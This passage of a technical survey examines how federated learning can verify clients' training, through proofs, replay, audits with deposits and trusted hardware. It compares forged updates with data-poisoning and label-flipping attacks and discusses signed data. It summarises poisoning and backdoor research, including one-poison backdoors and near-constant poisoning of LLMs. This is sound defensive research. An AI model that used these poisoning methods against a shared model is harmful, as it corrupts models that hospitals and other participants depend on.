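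A server can also run a full outlier-based rule on updates it cannot see. In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025), each client splits its update into random-looking shares and sends one to every other client. The clients compute distances from the shares, and the server uses these distances for nearest-neighbour mixing and Krum. The server learns the distances and the final result, but no individual update. The number of clients must be more than three times the number of attackers, and more than twice the combined number of attackers and clients that might pool their shares to spy on others. Ten hospitals can tolerate three attackers, but the updates then stay private only if no hospitals pool their shares. The scheme requires a lot of communication, because the data each client sends grows with the number of weights times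 the square of the number of clients.

*VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) uses "verifiable" in yet another sense, to mean that clients prove they formed their encrypted models and key shares correctly. This stops a malicious client from disrupting the decryption, but a client can still make up a model and encrypt it correctly.

All these systems can reject an update that breaks the rules, but none can verify that an acceptable update came from training. For example, a free-rider that sends an update of zero can validly prove that the update is within the bound.

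### Proofs that the server ran its filter

Clients may distrust the server too. A hacked server could discard one hospital's updates and claim the filter rejected them, or announce a model unrelated to the updates it received.

Lesaignoux and colleagues let outsiders check for this. Every client publishes a commitment to each entry of its update on a public board where nobody can alter or delete anything. The server receives the updates themselves, computes the cosine between each one and their sum, and averages those whose cosine is above a threshold. It then proves that it computed the cosines, the comparisons and the average correctly, without revealing which clients it rejected. The verifiers take the list of clients from the board, so a server that leaves one out can't produce a valid proof.

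They chose a simple filter because proving that sorting and pairwise distances were done correctly takes a lot of computation. Across three datasets and six attacks, the filter lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 2.8 for the median, 4.1 for Krum and 1.8 for their earlier filter, which is too complex to prove efficiently. For 100 clients and 100,000 weights, they estimate that the server would need 108 seconds to produce the proof and a verifier would need 9 seconds to check it. For 1,000 clients and a million weights, they estimate 30 minutes to produce the proof and 14 minutes to check it.

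A filter can be unfair even when the server proves that it applied the filter correctly. Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that always dividing clients into two groups could exclude up to half of them when everyone is honest. The server could supply a valid proof for each of these false rejections.

The filter by Han and colleagues, which removes models unusually far from a reference, comes with proofs that clients can check in 3 milliseconds. The server produces them in 33 seconds for a small image model and 100 seconds for a larger one. To keep the proofs short, the server checks a matrix product $AB = C$ by proving that $A(Bv) = Cv$ for a random vector $v$, rather than proving every step of the product. A wrong $C$ would almost certainly fail this test, which takes on the order of $n^2$ multiplications for $n \times n$ matrices instead of $n^3$.

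These times cover only one layer of each model. In the small image model, that layer has 7,936 of about 1.2 million weights. Han and colleagues also describe a version that uses all the weights, for attackers who adapt to the defence, but its proofs would take much longer.

In *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, Qin, Yang and Tang (2026) check, without cryptographic proofs, whether the server included a client's update. In each round, one secretly chosen client plants a harmless backdoor in its own update, triggered by a two-by-two-pixel mark. If the new shared model doesn't respond to the mark, the server probably omitted or altered the update. They report a 99.99% chance of detecting a server that omits updates for 100 rounds, and their method was more than 1,000 times faster than cryptographic alternatives on a common image model. However, it could interfere with other defences. The client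 enlarges the backdoor's part of the update so that it survives averaging, and a norm bound might shrink it. The update would also fail a check that it came from ordinary training, unless the prescribed procedure included the backdoor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A client can prove execution integrity directly by committing to its training input $z_i$ and giving a zero-knowledge proof that $x_i = \mathrm{Train}(w_t, z_i; \Pi)$ for the committed input. The verifier needs to trust only the cryptography and learns nothing about the data beyond what the update reveals.

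To make such a proof, the client expresses the training as a long list of additions and multiplications and proves that it did them all correctly. These proof systems work with whole numbers, so designers usually scale and round the decimals. For example, multiplying 0.3 by 1,024 and rounding gives 307. A proof of one training step has to cover how the client computed the model's predictions, calculated the gradient and changed the weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single prediction because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the previous one, and many steps involve randomness.

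*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image network. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a newer system that takes less than a second per step for ten million weights, but still describes such methods as too slow for practical use. A client that takes 50 steps per round would need more than 12 hours to prove them with Kaizen, but less than a minute with the newer system. Proofs may therefore already be fast enough for a small model that hospitals train over several weeks. For large language models, *zkLLMPoT* describes proving every gradient calculation as impractical with current techniques.

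Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove the finished model's loss instead of the training computation. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses test sentences, so it can't tune the model to them. It then proves the model's loss on those sentences. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. As Liang and colleagues state, the proof doesn't cover how the trainer obtained the weights. In federated learning, it would only show the loss of a client's hidden weights, so a free-rider with a copy of a good model could pass.

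### Replaying the training

Repeating a computation takes much less computing power than proving it. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes a scheme in which the trainer keeps a log of the training data, the weights at regular intervals and the examples used in between. A verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the training steps up to the next saved set and checks whether the result is close enough to it. The scheme's inventors suggested using it in federated learning to check clients' work. But the verifier needs the training data, which the clients don't want to share.

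The verifier can't simply require an exact match, because computers round after every operation, which makes the result depend on the order of operations. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. *Verde* (2025) explains that graphics processors split sums among many parallel units, so different chips add the same numbers in different orders. Two honest runs can therefore end with slightly different weights.

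A cheating trainer can exploit the tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes attacks that pass verification with less computation than honest training. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and the trainer wants to claim to have reached weights that lie 10 units from the starting point. It invents 100 saved versions at intervals of 0.1 and alters the data so that training on them barely changes the weights. When the verifier repeats any interval, the result is about 0.1 from the next saved version, so the check passes. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that if two different logs lead to the same model, the model appears both to have been trained on certain examples and not to have been.

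Replaying the computation exactly would remove the need for a tolerance. *Verde* includes a software library that fixes the order of operations so that different chips give identical results. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) leave the training software unchanged and reproduce its rounding afterwards. They worked out how several generations of Nvidia chips round and order their sums, and reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. A verifier would also have to reproduce the other operations used in training.

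Liu and Sharma move the replay to the trainer's own machine, so the data don't have to leave it. Their software records a short fingerprint of the weights, the data and the optimiser's state at every step. It links the records so that changing one later would invalidate the chain, and it reruns randomly chosen steps. For a language model with two billion weights, this increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. They designed the method for researchers who publish models, but it would suit federated learning too.

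The trainer controls the machine and may be dishonest. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or alter the small, deliberately obscured program that signs the records, but a skilled attacker with full control of a client might well do so. Liu and Sharma also describe a stricter version that replaces this assumption with cryptographic proofs, but they chose the obscured program because it is faster.

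### Trusted hardware and repeated work

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the owner of the machine can't easily read or change. It can run the training program and sign a statement that identifies the program and its output. The server then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the sealed area. Every client also needs a chip with enough computing power in its sealed area to train the model, which is easier to arrange for ten hospitals than for a million different phones.

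Designers can also put the sealed hardware on the server. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention SEAR, which uses it for robust aggregation. That protects the filtering, but the clients still train outside the hardware. Google's newer Gboard system also protects the training by moving it into the sealed hardware.

Another option is to have several machines do the same work and compare their results. *Verde* uses a form of this called refereed delegation. If two machines disagree, a referee finds the first step at which their results differ and repeats only that step. In the search that *TAO* (2025) describes, the machines commit to their state after every step, and the referee repeatedly halves the range that contains the first difference, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 steps. The referee can then search within the step for a single faulty operation.

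Refereed delegation requires only one honest machine, not an honest majority, but it at least doubles the computation. If the machines use different chips, they also need exactly reproducible operations or a tolerance for rounding differences. *TAO* uses a tolerance and acknowledges that new chips or software can shift the rounding enough to cause disputes between honest machines. A bigger obstacle in federated learning is that every machine needs the same training data. The approach suits a company that rents computers to train on its own data, but not a hospital that can't share its scans.

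### Private replay in OPFL

Su and colleagues' system, OPFL, replays a client's training without revealing the data. It uses secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties calculate with numbers that none of them can see. A hospital could split the value 7 into 12, −9 and 4 and give one share to each of three verifiers. No verifier learns the 7, but together they can add and multiply such hidden values and reveal only the final result. OPFL has six steps:

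1. Before training, the verifiers run about 100 honest steps both on a graphics processor and in MPC. They record how much the two gradients differ.
2. Each client pays a deposit and commits to the full sequence of inputs it will train on.
3. In each round, the client trains normally, commits to its gradient and sends the gradient to the verifiers in shares.
4. The verifiers check that the shares match the commitment, then select some updates at random for an audit.
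5. A client selected for an audit also sends the committed training input in shares. The verifiers repeat the training step in MPC and compare the two gradients.
6. If the difference is too large, the verifiers exclude the update and the client loses its deposit.

The client therefore fixes both its data and its gradient before it knows whether the verifiers will check them.

MPC and graphics processors represent numbers differently, so the two gradients never match exactly. Let $\Delta_j$ be the absolute difference for weight $j$, and let $Q_u(\Delta)$ be the value that a share $u$ of these differences doesn't exceed. An audited update must satisfy

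$$Q_u(\Delta) \;\le\; \alpha \cdot \max_{s}\, Q_u(\Delta^{(s)})$$

for 21 values of $u$ between 2% and 98%, where $s$ runs over the calibration steps and $\alpha$ is a safety factor of 3 or 4. The verifiers apply the same test to relative differences. They also limit the largest single difference, because an attacker who changed only 1% of the weights would otherwise escape all 21 tests.

### Why this threshold is not an outlier test

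OPFL still compares a distance with a threshold, but it measures the distance from a different point. Let $g_i$ be the correct gradient for the client's committed data and $a_i$ anything the client added to it, so that $x_i = g_i + a_i$. An outlier-based rule measures the distance from a centre $v$ that it derives from other clients or a reference. OPFL measures the distance from the replayed gradient $x_i'$:

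$$x_i - v = (g_i - v) + a_i , \qquad x_i - x_i' = (g_i - x_i') + a_i .$$

Unusual data can make $g_i - v$ large even for an honest client, but $g_i - x_i'$ contains only numerical differences between two runs of the same computation. The tolerance therefore depends on the hardware and software, not on how much the clients differ.

In the example with seven clients, suppose the client that sent 3.0 trained honestly on unusual data. Replaying its training might give 3.001, so it would pass the audit, although the trimmed mean discards its update. Now suppose the client that sent 1.0 made the number up, and training on its committed data would have given 1.2. It would fail the audit, although Krum would have chosen its update. Clients using the mimic attack would also fail the audit, unless their own committed data happened to produce the gradient they copied.

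### How well OPFL separates honest from altered updates

Su and colleagues tested OPFL on LeNet, an image classifier with 431,000 weights, and on two language models, BERT with 110 million weights and Qwen3 with 600 million. For the language models, they trained only a small set of weights added to the last two layers. In one test, clients reused old gradients, reversed them, enlarged them or trained on labels other than the ones they had committed to. OPFL rejected all these attacks and accepted all the honest steps.

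In a harder test, the attacker knew the full verification rule. The attacker changed an honest gradient to turn one of the model's correct predictions into a wrong one, while trying to pass the check. Su and colleagues made 200 attempts per model at each of seven strengths, with changes ranging from 1% of the honest gradient's length to ten times its length. The table shows the highest success rate at any strength.

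| Check | LeNet | BERT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.0% | 35.0% |
| RoFL, bound on total length (L2) | 90.5% | 33.5% | 7.0% |
| RoFL, bound on the largest entry | 99.5% | 37.5% | 32.0% |
| EIFFeL, distance from a reference | 89.5% | 32.0% | 7.0% |
| RiseFL, random directions | 98.0% | 34.5% | 12.4% |
| OPFL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bounds worked best against very large changes. On LeNet, the limit on total length had no effect on changes up to twice as long as the honest gradient, and at twice the length the attack succeeded in 90% of cases. At ten times the length, the limit reduced the success rate from 100% to 37%. OPFL also rejected the moderate changes because it had the correct gradient for comparison.

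The comparison favours OPFL in some ways. Su and colleagues implemented only the acceptance rules of the other systems, and set the length limits at the largest value among the first 100 honest gradients. Tighter limits would have stopped more attacks but might have rejected more honest updates. The researchers also applied each altered gradient to the model on its own, whereas a real server would average it with other clients' updates. The bounds are meant only to limit a client's influence on that average. Finally, zero successes in 200 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

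The results also depend on enough calibration. Su and colleagues calibrated OPFL for BERT on short sentences and then measured how often it rejected honest steps under other conditions.

| Calibration steps | Same conditions | Longer sentences | Different dataset | Different graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 4.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

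Even a low rate of false rejection matters when a client can lose its deposit. If each audit wrongly fails with probability 2%, an honest client that faces ten independent audits has an 18% chance of failing at least one. These false rejections would affect clients whose hardware or input lengths differ from those used in calibration, not clients with rare diagnoses in particular. A federation can correct this by calibrating on more machines and inputs, without sharing patient data.

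### What private replay costs

To estimate the cost, Su and colleagues considered five clients that train a version of LeNet with only 61,700 weights for 1,000 rounds. Each client computes one gradient per round from a single example, for a total of 5,000 gradients. One unit of deposit in the table equals the computing cost that a client saves by skipping 100 rounds.

| Method | Time for verification and aggregation | Deposit |
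|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs, slower version | 16,090 s | None |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, faster version | 12,190 s | None |
| MPC for every step | 1,920 s | None |
| OPFL, 10% of steps audited | 192 s | 1.11 |
| OPFL, 5% audited | 96 s | 1.12 |
| OPFL, 1% audited | 19 s | 1.76 |

At a 1% audit rate, OPFL is about 625 times faster than the faster zero-knowledge system, but most of the gain comes from checking fewer steps. A federation could also ask for zero-knowledge proofs of only 1% of the steps. Those proofs would take about 122 seconds, roughly six times as long as OPFL's replay method at the same rate.

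These times leave out communication, commitments and calibration. Communication can take up much of MPC's running time because the parties exchange messages throughout the calculation. Su and colleagues also took the zero-knowledge times from earlier work on different hardware, and they describe the comparison as a cost analysis, not a strict measurement of speed. The workload is tiny, so the table doesn't show how long it would take to audit a large model.

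OPFL also relies on a committee instead of trusting each client, and most of the committee's members must be honest. The experiments assumed three members who follow the protocol. If too many members collude, they can approve a forged update or reconstruct the scans from an audited step. Hospitals could choose outside institutions as verifiers, but a federation of phones would have to find verifiers that millions of strangers trust. Su and colleagues leave the choice of committee to other work.

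The basic design assumes one training step per round. Under federated averaging, a client takes several steps per round and would also have to commit to the weights after each one. A hospital with an archive of scans can commit to all its data in advance, but a phone that receives new messages every day would need to make new commitments as training continues.

### The chance of catching a cheating client

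If the verifiers audit each update with probability $p$ and always recognise a bad one, they catch a client that cheats in $k$ rounds with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^k .$$

| Audit rate | 1 bad round | 10 bad rounds | 100 bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.997% |

Random audits therefore work well against free-riders, who gain little unless they skip many rounds. At a 1% audit rate, a client that skips 300 rounds has about a 5% chance of escaping detection. An attacker who needs only one bad round has a 99% chance, and in the backdoor experiments a single enlarged update sometimes had a lasting effect.

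The deposit is meant to deter clients that an audit might miss. Su and colleagues set it at

$$\frac{1.1 \times \text{gain from cheating}}{P(\text{caught}) - 0.01} ,$$

where 0.01 allows for a 1% chance that an honest client loses its deposit by mistake. For 100 skipped rounds and a 1% audit rate, the deposit is 1.76 times the gain. For one bad round, the denominator is zero, so no deposit is large enough. Raising the audit rate to 10% brings the deposit down to about 12 times the gain, but only if the federation can estimate that gain. The value of a skipped training step is easy to estimate, while the value of a backdoor in a medical model is not, as Su and colleagues acknowledge for malicious behaviour in general.

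A norm bound can partly compensate for this weakness by limiting the damage from each unaudited update. Suppose one of 20 clients is an attacker that sends a bad update every round, and the server limits every update to length τ = 0.5. The attacker can then shift the average by at most 0.5/20 = 0.025 per round. At a 1% audit rate, an average of 99 bad updates get through before an audit catches the attacker, so it can move the model by about 2.5 on average before the server expels it. At a 10% audit rate, nine get through on average, and the expected shift is at most about 0.23.

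An outlier score could also help decide which updates to audit. The original proof-of-learning scheme included a check that replayed the largest updates first. In a federation, an honest children's hospital would then face more audits, but it could pass them, whereas an outlier-based rule would discard its updates. The verifiers would still need to choose some audits at random, because attackers could otherwise avoid being audited by keeping their updates ordinary.

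## Correct training on poisoned data

A client that expects an audit can commit to harmful data and train on them exactly as instructed. It would pass every audit in OPFL and keep its deposit because, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, the system does not establish whether a client's data are benign.

A client that trains correctly on poisoned data can sometimes send the same numbers as a forger. In least-squares regression with a single weight $w$, a data point with input 1 and label $y$ gives the gradient $w - y$. If $w$ is 0, the client can send the −59 from the first example in this reference by training on one such data point with label 59. But the gradient changes as the weight changes, whereas a forger can choose a new vector in every round. A fixed dataset may therefore not be able to do as much harm over a whole training run.

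### The equivalence theorem

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one important setting it can. The setting is personalised federated learning, in which each client $i$ has a model of its own, $u_i$, and all clients share a model $w$. Training minimises

$$\sum_i L_i(u_i, Z_i) + \lambda \sum_i \|w - u_i\|^2 ,$$

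where $Z_i$ is the client's dataset and $L_i$ its loss. The second sum pulls the personal models and the shared model together, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. In each round, client $i$ sends the gradient of its pull on the shared model, $2\lambda(w - u_i)$. If $\lambda$ is very large, all the models nearly coincide, which gives ordinary federated learning.

The theorem concerns one attacker who wants the shared model to end up at a target $w^\dagger$, while the other clients' datasets stay fixed. Two statements are then equivalent:

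- The attacker can bring the shared model to $w^\dagger$ by sending gradients of its choice that settle down to a limit.
- For every margin $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a dataset that brings the shared model to within $\varepsilon$ of $w^\dagger$ if the attacker trains on it as instructed.

The theorem has three main conditions. The first two are that every client's loss is convex and that the learning rate is constant. The third is that a client with enough honest data will obtain the personal model that suits it, to any accuracy and with high probability, whatever data the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this third condition local PAC* learning and prove that linear and logistic regression meet it. The theorem also holds if the pull depends on the plain distance between the models instead of the squared distance.

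The proof uses an intermediate attack called the model attack, in which the attacker fixes its personal model at some value $u$ and otherwise follows the protocol.

1. **From gradients to a model.** Suppose the attacker's gradients settle at $g$ while the shared model settles at $w^\dagger$. The attacker can get the same final gradient by fixing its personal model at $u = w^\dagger - g/(2\lambda)$. All the pulls on the shared model then cancel at $w^\dagger$, and because the losses are convex, that point is a minimum.
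2. **From a model to data.** The attacker draws random inputs and labels them as the model $u$ would. By local PAC* learning, enough of these examples bring its personal model as close to $u$ as it likes. The shared model then ends up close to the target.

The other direction is easier. A dataset produces some personal model, and the attacker can send the gradients that this model implies.

Suppose nine honest clients have so much data that their personal models stay at 2, and the attacker wants the shared model to be 7. Let $\lambda$ be ½, so each client sends $w - u_i$. At $w = 7$ the honest clients together send 45, so the attacker has to send −45, which requires a personal model of 52. It can get close to that by training on examples labeled 52. With 100 such examples the shared model ends up at about 6.96, and with 1,000 at about 6.996. The attack works because of the same guarantee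 that assures an honest client of a model that fits its data.

An attacker that trains correctly on poisoned data can disclose its whole dataset and prove that it followed every step, as Farhadkhani and colleagues point out. Where there is no clear right answer, as in content moderation or language, it can also claim that the data express its honest view. A server that discards the data as outliers may be discarding the views of a real minority.

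### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem compares the outcomes that the two kinds of attack can achieve, but doesn't limit how much data the attacker needs. In linear regression, one example is always enough, but its input grows in proportion to the number of clients and its label with the square of that number, so a simple check on the data would catch it. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the effect over many examples of ordinary size.

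Farhadkhani and colleagues tested a classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, who held 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. To find the personal model it needed for this, the attacker first estimated the other clients' gradients from the last change to the shared model. It then labelled images close to the boundary between the classes, which carry the most information about where that boundary lies. The attacker used only 2,000 images, against 60,000 honest ones, and the shared model relabelled all the digits as intended. However, the attacker's images contained values that no real pixel can have. A version with valid pixels worked equally well but needed much more data.

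Equivalent attacks can also both fail. When the pull depended on the plain distance, each client's gradient had a maximum length, and the attacker failed to take over the model by sending gradients. By the theorem, no dataset could have done so either. The geometric median limits each client's influence in the same way, while the mean does not.

With $q$ attackers among $n$ clients, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $q/(n-q)$ times the largest distance between two honest clients' preferred models, even if the attackers only poison their data. With two attackers among ten clients, this lower bound is a quarter of that distance.

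The theorem does not cover deep neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes the list of weights but not what the network computes, so a client has no single preferred list of weights. The theorem still applies if clients train only the last layer of a network.

### Images made to order

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tests whether the result extends to whole neural networks. The attack uses gradient inversion, which can reconstruct a client's private images from its gradient. The attacker instead starts with a harmful gradient and searches for images that would produce it.

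Images that produce exactly the gradient the attacker wants may not exist. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while the network had 1.6 million weights, so most vectors with 1.6 million entries aren't the gradient of any image. The attacker has to use the closest match it can find. In these experiments, it knew the current weights and the aggregation rule. It couldn't see the honest examples, but it had similar ones of its own. It made new images at every training step and added them to the batch.

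The most effective images imitated the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues, which hides a harmful gradient within the normal spread of gradients. Under plain averaging and ordinary SGD, three of four runs diverged when poisoned images made up 1% of each batch, although every image had valid pixel values. Images that imitated two cruder attacks at most slowed training slightly.

Bouaziz and colleagues also tried Multi-Krum, configured for 10% malicious gradients, on the gradients of individual images, as if each image were a client. When the small-shift images made up 1%, 5% and 10% of the batch, Multi-Krum accepted 92%, 91% and 97% of them. At 1% and 5%, it accepted almost none of the cruder images. Acceptance didn't always lead to serious damage, but at 5% the small-shift images drastically reduced accuracy.

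The results were very different with Adam, a common training method that rescales the combined gradient before each step. The table compares the best accuracy reached during training with forged gradients and with images that imitate them. Both use the small-shift attack under averaging, and guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Attacker's share of each batch | Forged gradients | Poisoned images | Epochs to best accuracy with poisoned images |
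|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3% | 66.3% | 7 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 65.7% | 10 |
| 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% | 22 |

A check of the computation would have greatly limited the damage here. An attacker who could forge gradients made the model useless at a share of 1%, while one who had to derive them from images mostly delayed training. Such a check would not always protect the model, since images imitating the two cruder attacks ruined a different type of network trained with Adam, though only at higher shares.

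The attack also weakened as Bouaziz and colleagues restricted the images more tightly. It did the most damage when the attacker could use any numbers, less when the numbers had to be valid pixels, and the least when each image had to be almost identical to a real one.

### Changing only the labels

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, went further and left the images untouched. Their attacker receives ordinary examples and may change only some of the labels. In each round, the attacker calculates how far each possible change would turn the combined gradient away from the honest one, then makes the most harmful changes its budget allows. For a linear classifier under plain averaging, they prove that no other choice of labels within that budget would turn the gradient further in that round.

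The attack also worked on a small neural network under the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, and did nearly as much damage as forged small-shift updates. Random label changes did less harm. But the trimmed mean cut only 10% of the values from each end, while the attacker's share ran from 5% to 45%, so most of its tests included more attackers than it was designed to handle.

For the same number of changed labels, the attacker did more damage by choosing them from a large set of examples than by changing most of the labels in a small set. A hospital with a big archive can therefore do more damage than its number of false labels would suggest.

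Unlike forged updates, label changes can alter a gradient only by a limited amount. In a linear classifier of this kind, if every image is scaled to length 1, changing one label changes that image's gradient by a vector of length √2, whatever the new label is. If one client in 100 changes all its labels, it can therefore shift the plain average by at most about 0.014 per round.

This limit helps explain the result in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024). If attackers can only change labels and the clients' data differ enough, no rule can improve on the error of plain averaging by more than a constant factor, and robust rules sometimes do worse. Averaging is a poor defence against clients that can send anything, but may be a reasonable choice once a federation has verified the training and knows that the inputs are genuine.

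### What a commitment in advance rules out

Both attacks depend on choosing new data or labels after seeing the current model. OPFL rules this out by making each client commit to its full sequence of training inputs. A client could still try to predict the model and prepare suitable images for each round, but its predictions would become less reliable as other clients' updates changed the model. Bouaziz and colleagues leave for future work the case of attackers who have fewer chances to remake their data.

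The commitment has to cover the order of the examples as well as their content. Otherwise a client could commit to two copies of every scan, one labeled correctly and one falsely, and train in each round on whichever copy did more harm.

In earlier experiments, attackers who had to choose their data in advance did little damage to the overall accuracy of neural networks. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) cites an attack that added 3% poisoned examples to the training set and lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on MNIST and 5.5 on CIFAR-10. Changing the MNIST network's weights directly, by a smaller total amount, lowered accuracy by almost 25 points.

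Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether attackers simply hadn't found the right data. Training can settle at a target model only if the poisoned examples cancel the pull of the clean ones there. If $g_c$ and $g_p$ are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples at the target, and there are $r$ poisoned examples for every clean one, this requires

$$g_c + r\,g_p = 0 .$$

In least-squares regression, an example can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so any $r$ above zero is enough. In logistic regression, an example that the model already classifies confidently has almost no gradient. As a result, the inner product of $g_p$ with the target weights $w$ can never be lower than about −0.28, whatever the data. If the inner product of $g_c$ with $w$ is positive, the attacker therefore needs

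$$r \ge \frac{w \cdot g_c}{0.28} .$$

If that inner product is 0.14, for instance, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones. With fewer poisoned examples, no dataset can produce the target. Lu and colleagues also built a stronger attack than the earlier ones, so the small losses above are not an upper limit.

A backdoor requires far less data because the attacker doesn't have to overcome the clean examples on ordinary inputs. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a single poisoned example plants a backdoor with high probability and barely affects ordinary performance. The attacker needs to know only rough limits on the inputs and some training settings. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*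 (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly grows with dataset size. Further training on clean data may remove such backdoors in some settings.

Both results concern training on one pooled dataset, without an aggregation rule. But the attacks don't require the attacker to change its data during training, so a commitment alone can't prevent them.

### What theory predicts for verified clients

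If every client provably trained on committed data, the worst-case training error would still be of the same order. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, show that when a fraction δ of clients poison their data, the honest clients' loss can exceed its minimum by an amount of order

$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\mu} ,$$

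where $\mu$ again measures how sharply the loss curves. A suitable robust method achieves the same order against clients that may send anything.

In the earlier example with the best weights 0 and 10, the attackers could commit to examples with the label 10, train correctly and pass every audit. The server would still not know whether the right answer was 0 or 2.

The error also depends on how the poisoned data are spread across clients. If a fraction of every client's examples is bad, the error depends on how much examples vary within a client, not on the heterogeneity ζ². When hospitals have very different patients, entirely false records at one hospital in ten can therefore do more harm than false records making up a tenth of every hospital's data.

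Verification does help the model to perform well on new data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, studied how much the trained model can change when one honest training example changes. A model that depends too heavily on single examples may fit its training data but do badly on others. With $q$ attackers among $n$ clients, the additional instability is of order

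$$\frac{q}{n-q} \ \text{ under data poisoning, and at least } \ \sqrt{\frac{q}{n-2q}} \ \text{ with forged updates,}$$

if at least a third of clients are attackers. The proof uses a robust rule that averages the $n-q$ updates that agree most closely. Forgers can watch for a tiny change in the honest updates and then abruptly change what they send. Data poisoners can't, because their datasets are fixed and every update must be a gradient of the agreed loss.

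The gap is largest when attackers are nearly half the clients. For smaller numbers, Boudou and colleagues have no proof that the order differs, but in a simulation with 15 clients, forged updates did more harm than poisoned data at every number of attackers from one to seven. They note that the 2022 equivalence theorem covers training without a robust aggregation rule, so it doesn't contradict their result.

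### Using both kinds of defence

An outlier-based rule and a check of the computation fail in different cases, so Boudou and colleagues recommend combining cryptographic proofs with robust learning. The table assumes that the verifiers audit the update in question.

| What the client does | Check of the computation | Outlier-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forges an extreme update | Rejects it | Removes or limits it |
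| Forges an update within the honest spread | Rejects it | Usually accepts it |
| Copies the last change to the model | Rejects it | Usually accepts it |
| Trains on data that give an extreme gradient | Accepts it | Removes or limits it |
| Trains on harmful data that give ordinary gradients | Accepts it | Usually accepts it |
| Trains honestly on rare data | Accepts it | May reject it |

The aggregation rule helps with the client with the label 52, which passes its audit. When the shared model is at 2, this client sends −50 while the honest clients send 0, so its update does not affect the median. The audit helps by forcing an attacker to find data that produces the update it wants to send, and the Adam experiment shows how much harder that can be.

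A children's hospital that has passed its audit can still lose its influence if the server applies Krum as well. A federation that verifies training can reduce this risk by choosing a milder rule, such as a loose norm bound, because the data and the loss already restrict what a client can send. How loose the bound can be depends on the model. Least-squares regression, for example, allows arbitrarily large gradients unless the federation also limits the inputs and labels. A client can prove in zero knowledge that its committed data lie within such limits.

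The two defences are also hard to use together. Su and colleagues suggest robust aggregation as a complement to OPFL, but they assume that secure aggregation or a similar method combines the updates after the audit, so the server would not see individual updates. The verifiers would also have to run the outlier-based rule, which would take more computation and communication.

### Signed data and known origins

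Neither defence establishes where the data came from. A digital signature can help, because it shows which person or device issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. For example, if a hospital's scanner signed every image it took, the hospital could prove that it trained only on signed images, which would rule out images made by gradient inversion. If the federation later found a harmful example, it could also trace where that example came from. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say this kind of traceability is widely accepted as critical for security.

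Trusted hardware does not replace signatures. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) points out that such hardware can't by itself settle disputes about which data someone used for training, and recommends combining it with records of the data's origin and cryptographic proofs.

A signature doesn't make a record true. If a phone's owner types a false sentence a thousand times, the phone can sign it and the signature will be valid. Farhadkhani and colleagues argued in 2022 that learning systems should use only signed data but couldn't fully trust even that, because real users also want to promote their own views and products. A hospital could also distort what the model learns about a disease by choosing which of its genuine scans to include.

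Requiring certified data would also exclude most of what people write. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that a billion people writing 300 words a day produce about 10<sup>15</sup> words in ten years, while the English Wikipedia has about four billion. A keyboard model needs to learn from everyday messages, and no authority can certify that these messages are sincere.

Medical data are easier to certify, but a scanner can sign only the image, not the diagnosis. The hospital can still change the labels, which is all that El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker needs to do. A federation could ask a radiologist from outside the hospital to sign each label as well, but that radiologist would have to see the scan, which federated learning is meant to keep within the hospital.
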